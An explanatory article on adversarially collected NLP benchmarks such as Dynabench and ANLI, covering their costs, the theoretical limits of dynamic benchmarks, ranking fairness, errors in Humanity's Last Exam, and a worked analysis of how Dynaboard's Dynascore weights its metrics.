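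Organizers also have to decide how to combine the rounds. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every round, along with any good static test, and perhaps giving older rounds less weight. The weighting can change the ranking. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa and XLNet on the same data, including all three rounds of ANLI. RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three tests, while XLNet scored 67.6%, 50.7% and 48.3%. If each round counts equally, RoBERTa leads by 55.7% to 55.5%. If each round counts twice as much as the one before it, XLNet leads by 51.7% to 49.9%. RoBERTa may have trailed XLNet on the later rounds because writers wrote those questions to fool RoBERTa.

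A changing test also makes it hard to compare results from different years. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers already cope with this. WMT, a translation contest, uses new material every year, and nobody expects scores from 2014 and 2016 to be comparable. This shows that a field can work with changing tests, but measuring progress still requires running the old models on the new questions. Kiela and colleagues planned to have teams upload their models so that the platform could do this automatically. Its later evaluation system, Dynaboard, made this possible.

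Writers may also fixate on one weakness. If everyone in round 4 attacks a model's arithmetic, its developers may fix that and unknowingly bring back a problem with negation that they had solved in round 2. Each round would then seem to show progress while old problems kept returning. Kiela and colleagues again propose keeping the old rounds, just as software developers keep running old tests after adding new ones. They also suggest putting several types of model in the loop, so that the questions don't depend too heavily on the flaws of one.

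Future models cannot be in the loop, which Kiela and colleagues call "a very valid criticism". They hope that a mixture of good current models will be a reasonable substitute. ANLI's results partly support this hope. Writers aimed the round 2 and round 3 questions at RoBERTa, yet BERT, when trained only on SNLI and MNLI, scored about 29% on both tests, below the 33% expected from guessing. The two models evidently shared many weaknesses, but they are closely related, and a model built on different principles might fail on different questions.

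All four tasks have answers that software can compare with a label or a marked phrase. Many different summaries or translations of the same text can be acceptable, so the platform cannot easily tell whether the model has failed. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning such tasks into multiple-choice questions, or asking the writer whether the model's output is good enough. They expected to need more research before Dynabench could handle generated text.

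### Cost

Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of benchmark is expensive. According to figures they obtained from the datasets' creators, writing and validating an example cost about $1.00 for ANLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI (MultiNLI). Many attempts fail to fool the model, and people have to check the ones that seem to succeed. On average, ANLI's organizers needed between five and six examples to get one confirmed error in round 1, and about twelve in round 2.

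Examples cost even more to collect as models improve. In the first round of the question-answering task, writers took longer to produce each valid example when working against a stronger model, and people did worse at answering the resulting questions. Kiela and colleagues expected that expert linguists would eventually have to replace crowdworkers. They argue that the extra expense could still be worthwhile if the questions remain useful for longer.

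AI tools can also make writers more productive. Kiela (2022), in *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, described a question-answering experiment in which a text-generating model helped writers fool the model in the loop. The vMER was 6.08%, compared with 0.63% for ordinary data collection, and the typical example took about a fifth less time, so each confirmed error took roughly one-twelfth of the working time. Some improvement was to be expected, since writers in ordinary data collection are not trying to fool a model.

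### ANLI today

In 2020, Meta AI described ANLI as "impossible to saturate". OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Most developers then stopped reporting results on natural language inference (NLI) tasks. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper had included an NLI score. They tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families on ANLI's third round, and none reached 70%.

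Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran newer models on all three rounds in November 2026. Their results include these average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy on ANLI |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa | 56.1% |

The RoBERTa model was trained on ANLI's own examples, whereas the others answered from a short instruction. Grok was the only one that reasoned before answering, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on a smaller sample. DeepSeek's low score probably understates its ability, because its reasoning was switched off. The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, which have done far better than earlier models on other benchmarks, so the best current score may well be higher than 77.9%.

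The questions are still difficult for smaller models. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) gave six open models as many worked examples as would fit in a prompt of fixed length in *The ROI of Small Examples*. On ANLI's third round, the models' best scores ranged from about 50 to 67 out of 100 on F1 averaged across the three labels. On the first round of Dynabench's question-answering task, they reached between 58 and 69.

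Contamination does not seem to explain the higher scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the OLMo models and found text from more than 70% of the passages in ANLI's first two rounds, as expected for passages taken from Wikipedia. They rarely found the sentences that people had written to fool models. But exact searches can miss reworded copies, and most companies do not publish their training data.

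ANLI also has fewer shortcuts than MNLI. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from the questions, models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI. A person would struggle to answer many of these questions without the nouns, so a model that still gets them right is probably relying on other clues. This result supports ANLI in particular, but other researchers have questioned whether writing questions against a model generally produces better tests.

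Faulty questions don't account for most of the remaining errors either, if Nie and colleagues' own check is right. An expert reviewed 500 development examples from each round and flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. ANLI has therefore remained useful for distinguishing between models much longer than GLUE did. But both 2026 evaluations used questions written in 2019 or earlier. Without new rounds, ANLI has become a static benchmark, and since its questions and answers are public, a developer could train a model on them.

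## Does adversarial data collection give a better test?

Adversarial data collection means asking people to write questions that a particular model gets wrong, as Dynabench does. These questions are useful as training data if models that learn from them do better on other questions, and useful as a test if better models score higher on them. A thousand questions about one model's worst recurring error might be excellent for correcting that error but a poor way to compare the model with other models.

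Most of the experiments concern training. Training on adversarial questions helps models answer other adversarial questions, but often doesn't help with ordinary ones. There is less evidence about using adversarial questions to rank models, but it suggests that these tests are unfair to the model people were trying to fool and include faulty questions along with hard ones.

### Stronger models in the loop

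In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when workers write questions to fool increasingly strong models. They trained the older BiDAF model, then BERT and RoBERTa, on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers read a passage and kept asking questions until the model got one wrong. Workers wrote 12,000 questions that fooled each model, succeeding 59.4% of the time against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa.

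The questions also became harder for people. Other workers scored an F1 of 78.5 on the questions aimed at BiDAF, 76.9 on those aimed at BERT and 73.7 on those aimed at RoBERTa. F1 here gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Some of the extra difficulty therefore did not come from the particular weaknesses of models.

Bartolo and colleagues then trained new models on 10,000 questions of each kind. RoBERTa's F1 scores were:

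| Training questions | Test: ordinary SQuAD | Test: aimed at BiDAF | Test: aimed at BERT | Test: aimed at RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Aimed at BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Aimed at BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Aimed at RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

All three adversarial training sets greatly improved RoBERTa's scores on the adversarial tests. Questions written to fool the much weaker BiDAF were almost as useful for training as questions written to fool RoBERTa, so training data can stay useful after the model in the loop is obsolete. But RoBERTa got worse at ordinary questions, and the loss was larger when the model in the loop was stronger. Adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, instead of replacing it, avoided this loss.

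### A randomized comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, to try to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. They randomized so that differences between workers could not explain the results. All three groups saw the same passages and got the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions, and the project cost about $50,000.

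For the BERT comparison, Kaushik and colleagues made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same writers had written, including those that failed to fool BERT. The third contained ordinary questions.

Training on adversarial questions again helped on adversarial tests. A new RoBERTa model was tested on questions that Bartolo's workers had written to fool RoBERTa. It gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% of the time after training on ordinary questions.

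The results usually went the other way on 12 other question-answering datasets. BERT did significantly better after ordinary training on nine of them, and by more than ten percentage points on six. On biomedical questions, for example, it got 35.1% exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. Adversarial training often did help on DROP, a dataset that involves a lot of arithmetic. DROP's writers had also worked against a model, so this fits the pattern of adversarial training helping on adversarially collected questions.

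Discarding failed attempts made the training data worse. On SQuAD's test questions, BERT scored 42.6% after training on only the successful adversarial questions, 51.9% after training on the random selection, which included failed attempts, and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions. The result supports ANLI's practice of keeping failed attempts for training.

### Twenty rounds

Kaushik's experiment had only one round, but the case for Dynabench depends on repeating the process as models improve. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and asked workers to write sentences that did or did not follow from them. One group of workers wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model the researchers retrained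 after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, and other workers checked the labels.

For the test, the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same passages without a model in the loop, and later removed 21 that workers found unclear. This let them see whether adversarial training helped with difficult questions that nobody had written to fool a model.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate models. After that, more ordinary data helped little, while adversarial data kept improving accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Retraining the model in the loop also helped, since data collected against an unchanging model was less useful.

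Wallace and colleagues found likely reasons for this. Workers facing the retrained model wrote longer and more varied sentences, with fewer shortcuts. A program that saw only the sentence, not the passage, guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but after enough rounds, buying more ordinary examples would have helped little.

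The improvement was limited to the ten passages. On two existing tests with other texts, all three final models did about as well as the model they started from. The two experiments are therefore compatible. A single round of adversarial writing may be worse than ordinary writing, and many rounds may be better, but neither experiment showed a clear general improvement on unfamiliar material.

### How much the rounds can guarantee

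Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied the training question mathematically. Their basic model of a dynamic benchmark repeats three steps:

1. Developers train a model whose error rate on the current dataset is at most ε.
2. Annotators collect the examples that the model gets wrong, in the same proportions as they occur among all examples of interest.
3. The organizer makes the next dataset by mixing the starting data with the errors from every round so far. In the simplest version, each part has equal weight.

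At the end, the models decide each answer by majority vote. Shirali and colleagues assume that a perfect model exists, data is unlimited, annotators can find every kind of error, and the starting data closely resembles the examples people care about. The limits they proved are all the more discouraging because these assumptions are generous.

If developers could reach zero error on every dataset, three rounds would be enough for a majority vote of the models to always be right. Each new model would avoid all the earlier models' mistakes, so no two would be wrong about the same example.

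Suppose ε = 0.1. The first model is wrong on at most 10% of all examples, and these errors make up half of the second dataset. The second model is wrong on at most 10% of that dataset, so it is wrong on at most 20% of the first model's errors. The two models therefore share errors on at most 2% of all examples. The third dataset similarly limits how much the third model's errors overlap with those of the first two.

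A vote among three models fails only when at least two are wrong, so its error is at most a constant times ε². When ε is 10%, ignoring the constant gives an error of 1%, but the full argument guarantees only an error of at most about 6%.

More rounds do not improve the guarantee beyond the order of ε². Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and votes, there are cases in which the final error is at least ε²/8. This is because a later model can fail on data from earlier rounds. After 20 rounds with equal weights, the dataset has 21 parts, each making up less than 5% of the total. A model allowed to be wrong on 10% of the dataset could fail completely on two of those parts and still meet the target.

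The lower bound describes a worst case, so a real benchmark could do better. Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on a set of images and on SNLI to see whether the problem arises outside specially constructed cases. They kept only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so zero error was possible, and gave extra weight to each new model's mistakes. The error of the models' majority vote still levelled off above zero. The simulations used small models and no human writers, so they don't show when a platform like Dynabench would stall.

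A more complicated design has a better guarantee. The organizer runs three rounds and combines the resulting models by majority vote. Annotators collect the combined model's errors, and the organizer adds them to the data before running another three rounds. Repeating this once more gives three combined models, which then vote. The error is then O(ε³), or 0.1% in the example if constants are ignored. Shirali and colleagues proved that the design cannot guarantee ε⁴, which is what squaring the error again at the second level would give. The design also needs nine models in sequence, and each set of annotators has to wait for the previous stage to finish.

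Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose that 5% of examples have random yes/no labels, and a model is right on 99% of the others. The model will disagree with about half of the random labels, or 2.5% of all examples, while its real mistakes make up only 0.95%. About 72% of the apparent errors that annotators collect will therefore have random labels. Shirali and colleagues proved that when the share of randomly labelled examples is larger than ε, these examples become a substantial part of the dataset. No model can learn to predict random labels, so they are useless for training and add noise to test scores.

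### Does the test rank models correctly?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to Dynabench's approach because a test built from questions that a model gets wrong can omit skills that the task requires but the model already has. Suppose model A answers 90 out of 100 typical questions correctly, and the ten it gets wrong all involve negation. A test made from those ten covers only negation. Model B handles negation well but gets 20 of the original 100 questions wrong, all about dates. B scores 100% on the new test and A scores zero, although A is better on typical questions.

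Bowman and Dahl write that an adversarially collected test rewards models that are "different without being better". A developer could exploit this by training a new model on different data than the model in the loop was trained on, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

Kaushik's randomized experiment shows that question writers avoid what a model does well. In validation sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so the writers learned to ask about other things. In a test made from those questions, understanding dates would add much less to a model's score.

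Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary tests by varying the questions more and checking them more carefully. This is expensive because many questions in ordinary tests are easy for strong models. By their estimate, detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Adversarial selection saves money by removing the easy questions, but some of them are needed for a fair comparison. Dynabench's organizers recommended using ordinary tests as well, which would reveal model B's weakness on dates.

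Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how adversarially built test sets affect the rankings of 18 language models. Most of their experiments used software to filter existing questions instead of having people write new ones. The software trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process. The researchers did this with each of the 18 models on four datasets, and tested all 18 on the questions that remained.

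Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all models, but their ranking depended on which model did the filtering. On MNLI, most models originally scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. When scores are that close together, a few questions can change the ranking, so some of the instability was probably noise. On the two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

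The filtering model's drop in rank is harder to attribute to noise. Nearly every model fell in the ranking when it was tested on questions filtered with its own representations, usually by several places, and none rose. Filtering with stronger models also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. These questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a plain accuracy score does not distinguish between these cases.

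There is much less evidence from questions written by people, but it supports the same conclusion. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on the ANLI rounds written to fool it, while most other models were close to chance. In Bartolo's results, after training on all the available data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 65.1 to 62.2 on questions written to fool BERT, but BERT won by 54.2 to 52.7 on questions written to fool RoBERTa. On ordinary SQuAD questions, they were almost level.

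As with ANLI, questions that fooled one copy of a model did not always fool another. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data from a different random starting point, the new copy got 19.7% of the questions written to fool BERT exactly right, compared with zero for the original. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the model in the loop to judge a test's difficulty.

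### Newer tests and newer models

The experiments described so far used models that are much weaker than current ones. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, tested ten models released between 2020 and 2024 on four sets of questions that people had written to be hard for machines. They also collected answers from people, because a question that nobody can answer is not evidence of a weakness in models.

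They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each person or model and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))),

where β is the respondent's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ measures how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled respondents. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. An ambiguous question has a γ near zero, because skill makes little difference to the result.

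Sung and colleagues used these estimates to measure the human lead and discrimination separately. The human lead is how much more likely a skilled person is than a skilled model to answer correctly. Discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much the questions reveal about a respondent's skill.

| Dataset | Human lead | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia, written for this study) | 0.17 | 0.93 |
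| TrickMe (trivia) | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| FM2 (fact-checking) | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle (general knowledge) | −0.12 | 0.93 |

Models had overtaken people on FM2 and Bamboogle by 2022, so neither dataset was still adversarial. FM2 was also poor at distinguishing levels of skill, but Bamboogle distinguished them as effectively as AdvQA. A test can therefore remain useful for ranking models after it stops being adversarial. The most capable models in the study were from the GPT-4 generation, so people may have since lost their lead on the other two datasets as well.

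Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, applied adversarial selection to more recent models. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), writers had to check each question against models such as GPT-4o and o1 before submitting it. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models solve 800 of the 950 sound ones. The filter leaves 150 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 25%. Only careful checking by people can remove the faulty questions.

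Later reviews found many such errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The researchers had chosen questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the rate for the whole exam may differ.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with the help of experts and AI models. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not resolve the other 689. Revisions could correct a question's wording or worked solution as well as its answer, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. On items where the original question or answer was faulty, the gain was 30 to 40 points.

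The size of that gain suggests that many of the models' apparent failures were errors in the exam. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the reviewers used models' answers to help decide which questions were faulty. An average gain also doesn't show whether the original exam ranked the models incorrectly, since a faulty answer key can lower every model's score by a similar amount.

Bowman and Dahl suggest instead a competition in which adversarial writers try to fool each of several systems, and the organizer compares how hard each one was to fool. Every model then faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses, so a new model gains nothing by making different mistakes from the others. However, the organizer would need live access to every model and would have to pay for a new round of attacks whenever another model entered.

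## Dynaboard: running the submitted model and combining several metrics

In May 2021 Facebook added Dynaboard, an evaluation-as-a-service system that keeps submitted models so it can run them on later rounds of Dynabench questions. It combines five measurements, including speed and memory use, into one ranking score, the Dynascore. The rates for converting one measurement into another depend on which models are ranked, so adding one model can change every other model's score.

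### Running the submitted model

Developers prepare their models with a tool called Dynalab. Instructions from Facebook Research describe the process:

1. The developer writes a handler, a short program that passes each question to the model and returns the answer in the format the task requires. A sentiment model based on BERT needs about ten lines of code.
2. Dynalab tests the project on the developer's computer, and then tests it again inside a container, a sealed copy of the software environment on Dynabench's servers.
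3. The developer uploads the model, which joins a queue. An email arrives once the platform has installed it.
4. The platform runs the model on all of the task's datasets.
5. The developer sees the results and decides whether to publish them on the leaderboard.

Every model runs on the same virtual hardware, using ordinary processors instead of graphics chips and processing one question at a time. Ma and colleagues write that developers can no longer cherry-pick results, because the same copy of a model runs on every dataset. This stops a team from tuning one version for SNLI and another for ANLI, then reporting the better score on each. But a team could still upload ten versions and publish only the best, because it decides whether to publish each one. Some of the scoring data, such as SQuAD's development set, is also public, so a model may have been trained on it.

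*Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) explains that when a task's organizer uploads a new dataset, the platform automatically runs every uploaded model on it. The same applies if someone invents a better metric. By 2022, Dynabench had received 589 model uploads and hosted 191 datasets.

Old models stay in the comparison only as long as someone pays to run them. To spread the cost, Thrush and colleagues let organizers set up their own evaluation servers and remove models to suit their budgets. Once no server hosts a model, it isn't scored on the next dataset, just as it wouldn't have been under GLUE's system.

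The arrangement also suited small models. Dynalab could reject a project folder larger than about 2 GB, and Dynaboard's memory budget was 16 GB. GPT-3, released the year before, was far too large, since its 175 billion parameters take up about 350 GB at two bytes each. Developers had to assume the container had no internet access, so a handler could not forward questions to a commercial model through an API.

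Other platforms have adopted similar arrangements. Codabench, which has handled more than 600,000 submissions, accepts code and lets organizers connect their own computers to run it. Google's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* describes a system in which users write the tasks and Kaggle runs them on a selection of leading models, so the models' developers don't have to submit anything.

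### Which datasets count

Dynaboard tests models on more data than it uses to rank them. In 2021 the datasets were:

| Task | Counts toward the rank | Reported only |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | SNLI, two MNLI test sets, ANLI rounds 1–3 | Development sets of the same datasets, HANS, stress tests, Winogender |
| Question answering | SQuAD development set, AdversarialQA | AdversarialQA development set, 12 sets from the MRQA contest |
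| Sentiment | SST3, DynaSent | Their development sets, Amazon and Yelp reviews |
| Hate speech | Learning from the Worst | Its development set, HateCheck |

The organizers of each task choose these datasets and their weights, which are equal by default. If the two MNLI sets count separately, half of the performance score for inference comes from ANLI. Writers created the examples in two of ANLI's three rounds to fool RoBERTa, which probably puts it at a disadvantage against the other models.

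The "reported only" column can show problems that don't affect the ranking. For example, HANS tests whether an inference model relies on words that appear in both sentences, and a model could fail it badly and still rank first.

### The five metrics

Performance is the task's usual measure of correct answers. Ma and colleagues used F1 for all four tasks in their published results.

Throughput is the number of examples the model processes per second.

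Memory is the average number of gigabytes the model uses while running. Since less is better, Dynaboard subtracts this number from 16 GB to get "memory saved". ELECTRA-large, one of the first models it tested, used 25.3 GB on question answering, which would make its memory saved negative.

Fairness is the percentage of predictions that stay the same when software swaps gendered words, such as "sister" and "brother", and replaces names in the text with ones more common in another racial or ethnic group.

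Robustness is the percentage of predictions that stay the same after small changes to the input text, such as typos, altered punctuation and different capitalization.

Ma and colleagues admit that the fairness metric is crude. Replacing "his" with "her", for example, turns "this cat is his" into "this cat is her", and a model may change its answer because the sentence no longer makes sense. In the hate speech task, the training data left out abuse aimed at groups such as men and white people, so swapping identities can produce sentences unlike anything the model has learned from. Ma and colleagues decided that an imperfect metric was better than none. They advise that a high score does not establish that a model is fair, although a low score shows room for improvement.

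Fairness and robustness both measure consistency, whether or not the answers are right, so a program that gives the same answer to every input scores 100 on both.

### Why one ranking does not suit everyone

The idea behind the Dynascore comes from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*. They treated leaderboards and the people who use models as two kinds of consumer, and compared the benefit each gets from a model, which economists call utility. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy doesn't reward a model for being cheaper to run, handling unusual text better or treating groups of people more equally, although users may value all of these.

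The value of a gain in accuracy also depends on the size of the model. Suppose a simple program scores 78% on a task, a somewhat larger one 81%, and a very large model 92%. A small model that scores 85% could be the best choice for someone who cannot run the largest one. But it would only take second place on the leaderboard, so developers competing for first place have little reason to build it.

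Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that developers build efficient models anyway, because smaller, faster models are useful. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, while keeping 97% of its language understanding. They argue that leaderboards could strengthen this incentive by publishing measures such as model size and speed. Users could then choose how much weight to give each measure, and exclude any model that is too large for them.

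Dynaboard lets users choose the weights, but a weighted average cannot express every preference. Ma and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants the smallest and fastest model that reaches 80% accuracy. If the engineer weights speed and memory heavily, a tiny model with 60% accuracy may rank first. The engineer needs a filter that removes every model below 80%, the kind of option Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had recommended.

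### From five metrics to one score

Dynaboard has to convert examples per second, gigabytes and percentages into a common unit before it can average the metrics. Ma and colleagues rejected z-scores, a standard method that measures how many standard deviations a model is from the average, because one extreme value can distort the result. T5, a Google language model, used so much memory that its average z-score on inference was lower than that of a program that always gives the same answer.

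They borrowed a different method from economics. The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one good that a person would give up for one more unit of another while remaining equally satisfied. If people would give up 0.5 GB of saved memory for one more point of performance, then each gigabyte saved is worth two points. Dynaboard estimates such an exchange rate for each metric from the models on the leaderboard:

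1. Sort the models by performance.
2. For each pair of neighbors, divide the difference in the metric by the difference in performance, and ignore the sign.
3. Average these ratios to get the exchange rate.
4. Divide each model's value for the metric by the exchange rate, which converts it into points of performance.
5. Take a weighted average, in which performance counts for 0.5 and each of the other four metrics for 0.125.

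If *P* is performance, *T* throughput, *S* memory saved, *F* fairness and *R* robustness, and *r* is the exchange rate for each metric, then

Dynascore = 0.5*P* + 0.125(*T*/*r*<sub>T</sub> + *S*/*r*<sub>S</sub> + *F*/*r*<sub>F</sub> + *R*/*r*<sub>R</sub>).

A higher exchange rate makes a metric count for less. At 0.5 GB per point, saving a gigabyte is worth two points, but at 10 GB per point it is worth a tenth of a point.

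Step 2 ignores the sign because there is often no trade-off to measure. Suppose model A beats model B by one point of performance and also saves 2 GB more memory. Everyone should prefer A, so the pair does not show how much memory anyone would give up for performance. Ma and colleagues assume that B would be as attractive as A if B instead saved 2 GB more than A. This assumption lets them use every pair, but they offer no evidence that users' preferences work this way.

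The source of the exchange rates is also questionable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had suggested asking users what they would pay for a faster model, or recording which models they choose. Dynaboard instead bases its default rates on differences between the models that developers happened to submit, which may have little to do with what users want.

### The inference leaderboard, step by step

Ma and colleagues published these measurements for natural language inference:

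| Model | Performance | Throughput | Memory used (GB) | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 69.54 | 7.41 | 5.71 | 91.97 | 75.70 |
| RoBERTa | 69.07 | 9.23 | 4.82 | 90.94 | 74.82 |
| ALBERT | 67.29 | 9.60 | 2.18 | 89.94 | 74.12 |
| T5 | 67.16 | 7.10 | 10.62 | 91.89 | 73.47 |
| BERT | 64.82 | 9.39 | 4.13 | 92.11 | 66.38 |
| Always "neutral" | 32.41 | 77.33 | 1.15 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
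| FastText | 31.29 | 73.94 | 2.20 | 83.23 | 69.14 |

The first five are language models of the same general type. FastText is a much simpler text classifier, and the program that always answers "neutral" is a baseline.

The paper does not print the exchange rates, but a reader can calculate them from the table. DeBERTa and RoBERTa differ by 0.89 GB of memory and 0.47 points of performance, so their memory ratio is 0.89/0.47, or 1.89. The other ratios are:

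| Neighbors | Performance gap | Throughput | Memory | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, RoBERTa | 0.47 | 3.87 | 1.89 | 2.19 | 1.87 |
| RoBERTa, ALBERT | 1.78 | 0.21 | 1.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| ALBERT, T5 | 0.13 | 19.23 | 64.92 | 15.00 | 5.00 |
| T5, BERT | 2.34 | 0.98 | 2.77 | 0.09 | 3.03 |
| BERT, always "neutral" | 32.41 | 2.10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Always "neutral", FastText | 1.12 | 3.03 | 0.94 | 14.97 | 27.55 |
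| Average (exchange rate) | | 4.90 | 12.02 | 5.51 | 6.48 |

DeBERTa saves 16 − 5.71 = 10.29 GB of memory, so its Dynascore is

0.5 × 69.54 + 0.125 × (7.41/4.90 + 10.29/12.02 + 91.97/5.51 + 75.70/6.48) ≈ 38.6.

The published score is 38.83. Rounding in the table explains at most about 0.15 of the difference, so the platform's calculation probably differed from this one in at least one detail. The difference is nearly the same for every model, so the order of the models and the gaps between them match the published results almost exactly.

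Performance contributes 34.77 of DeBERTa's 38.6 points, or 90% of the score, although its weight is only half. Memory contributes about 0.1 points. A reader therefore needs the exchange rates as well as the weights to judge how much each metric influences the score.

The ratios also show that some of the rates have little to do with trade-offs. For robustness, only one of the six pairs involves a trade-off, because in the other five the model with better performance is also more robust. The largest robustness ratio, 27.55, comes from comparing FastText with a program that always answers "neutral". That pair contributes 71% of the total behind the robustness rate, though neither model is a serious candidate for this task.

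### Removing one model

ALBERT and T5 differ by only 0.13 points of performance, but T5 uses 8.44 GB more memory. Their memory ratio is 64.92, more than 20 times as large as any other in the table. Without T5, ALBERT's next neighbor is BERT, with a memory ratio of 0.79. Removing T5 also lowers the memory exchange rate from 12.02 to 1.04, which makes a gigabyte of saved memory count almost 12 times as much. The throughput rate falls from 4.90 to 1.86 and the fairness rate from 5.51 to 3.77, while the robustness rate rises slightly, to 6.80.

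Applying these rates to the same measurements gives new scores for the remaining models:

| Model | Published | Recalculated with T5 | Recalculated without T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 38.83 | 38.61 | 40.95 |
| RoBERTa | 38.61 | 38.39 | 40.89 |
| ALBERT | 37.72 | 37.50 | 40.30 |
| T5 | 37.53 | 37.32 | – |
| BERT | 36.36 | 36.14 | 38.74 |
| Always "neutral" | 22.78 | 22.53 | 28.35 |
| FastText | 21.13 | 20.90 | 26.31 |

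Every remaining score rises by at least two points, although none of the models has changed. DeBERTa's lead over RoBERTa shrinks from 0.22 to 0.06, because RoBERTa is faster and uses less memory, and both advantages now count for more.

New entries can also reverse the order of two existing models. Suppose three models join the leaderboard that excludes T5. Their performance scores are 72, 75 and 78, and they match DeBERTa on every other metric. They add three ratios of zero to each average, so all the exchange rates fall by three-eighths. RoBERTa then beats DeBERTa by 44.71 to 44.65. A developer could try to exploit this by uploading models chosen for their effect on the exchange rates.

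Scores changed in this way on Dynabench itself. A question-answering leaderboard published by Thrush and colleagues in 2022 contains the eight models from the year before and two new ones. RoBERTa's five measurements are the same as in 2021, but its Dynascore rose from 42.54 to 43.11. According to the formula, adding the two models should raise the score by about 0.54, close to the actual 0.57. A program that returned the whole passage as its answer gained more, rising from 15.47 to 17.07, mainly because it is very fast and the exchange rate for throughput had fallen. The order of the original eight did not change.

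### Can users correct the exchange rates?

New entries change the scores, so Ma and colleagues write that a Dynascore "only has meaning in the context of all the other models" on its leaderboard, and they ask anyone who quotes one to give the datasets, the weights and the date. They defend the exchange rates as a starting point that users can adjust by changing the weights.

Changing the weights can change the rankings substantially. Ma and colleagues show a sentiment leaderboard on which FastText comes last under the default settings. When a user divides the weight among accuracy, throughput and memory, FastText rises to third, ahead of ALBERT, BERT and T5. This ranking is reasonable for someone who needs a fast, small model and can accept many more errors.

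But the exchange rates can still change after a user adjusts the weights. Doubling the weight on memory in effect halves its exchange rate, which on the inference leaderboard would fall from about 12 GB per point to 6. Removing T5 would then lower the rate to about 0.5, and memory would count for far more than the user had intended. To keep the same trade-off, the user would have to reset the weights after every new entry.

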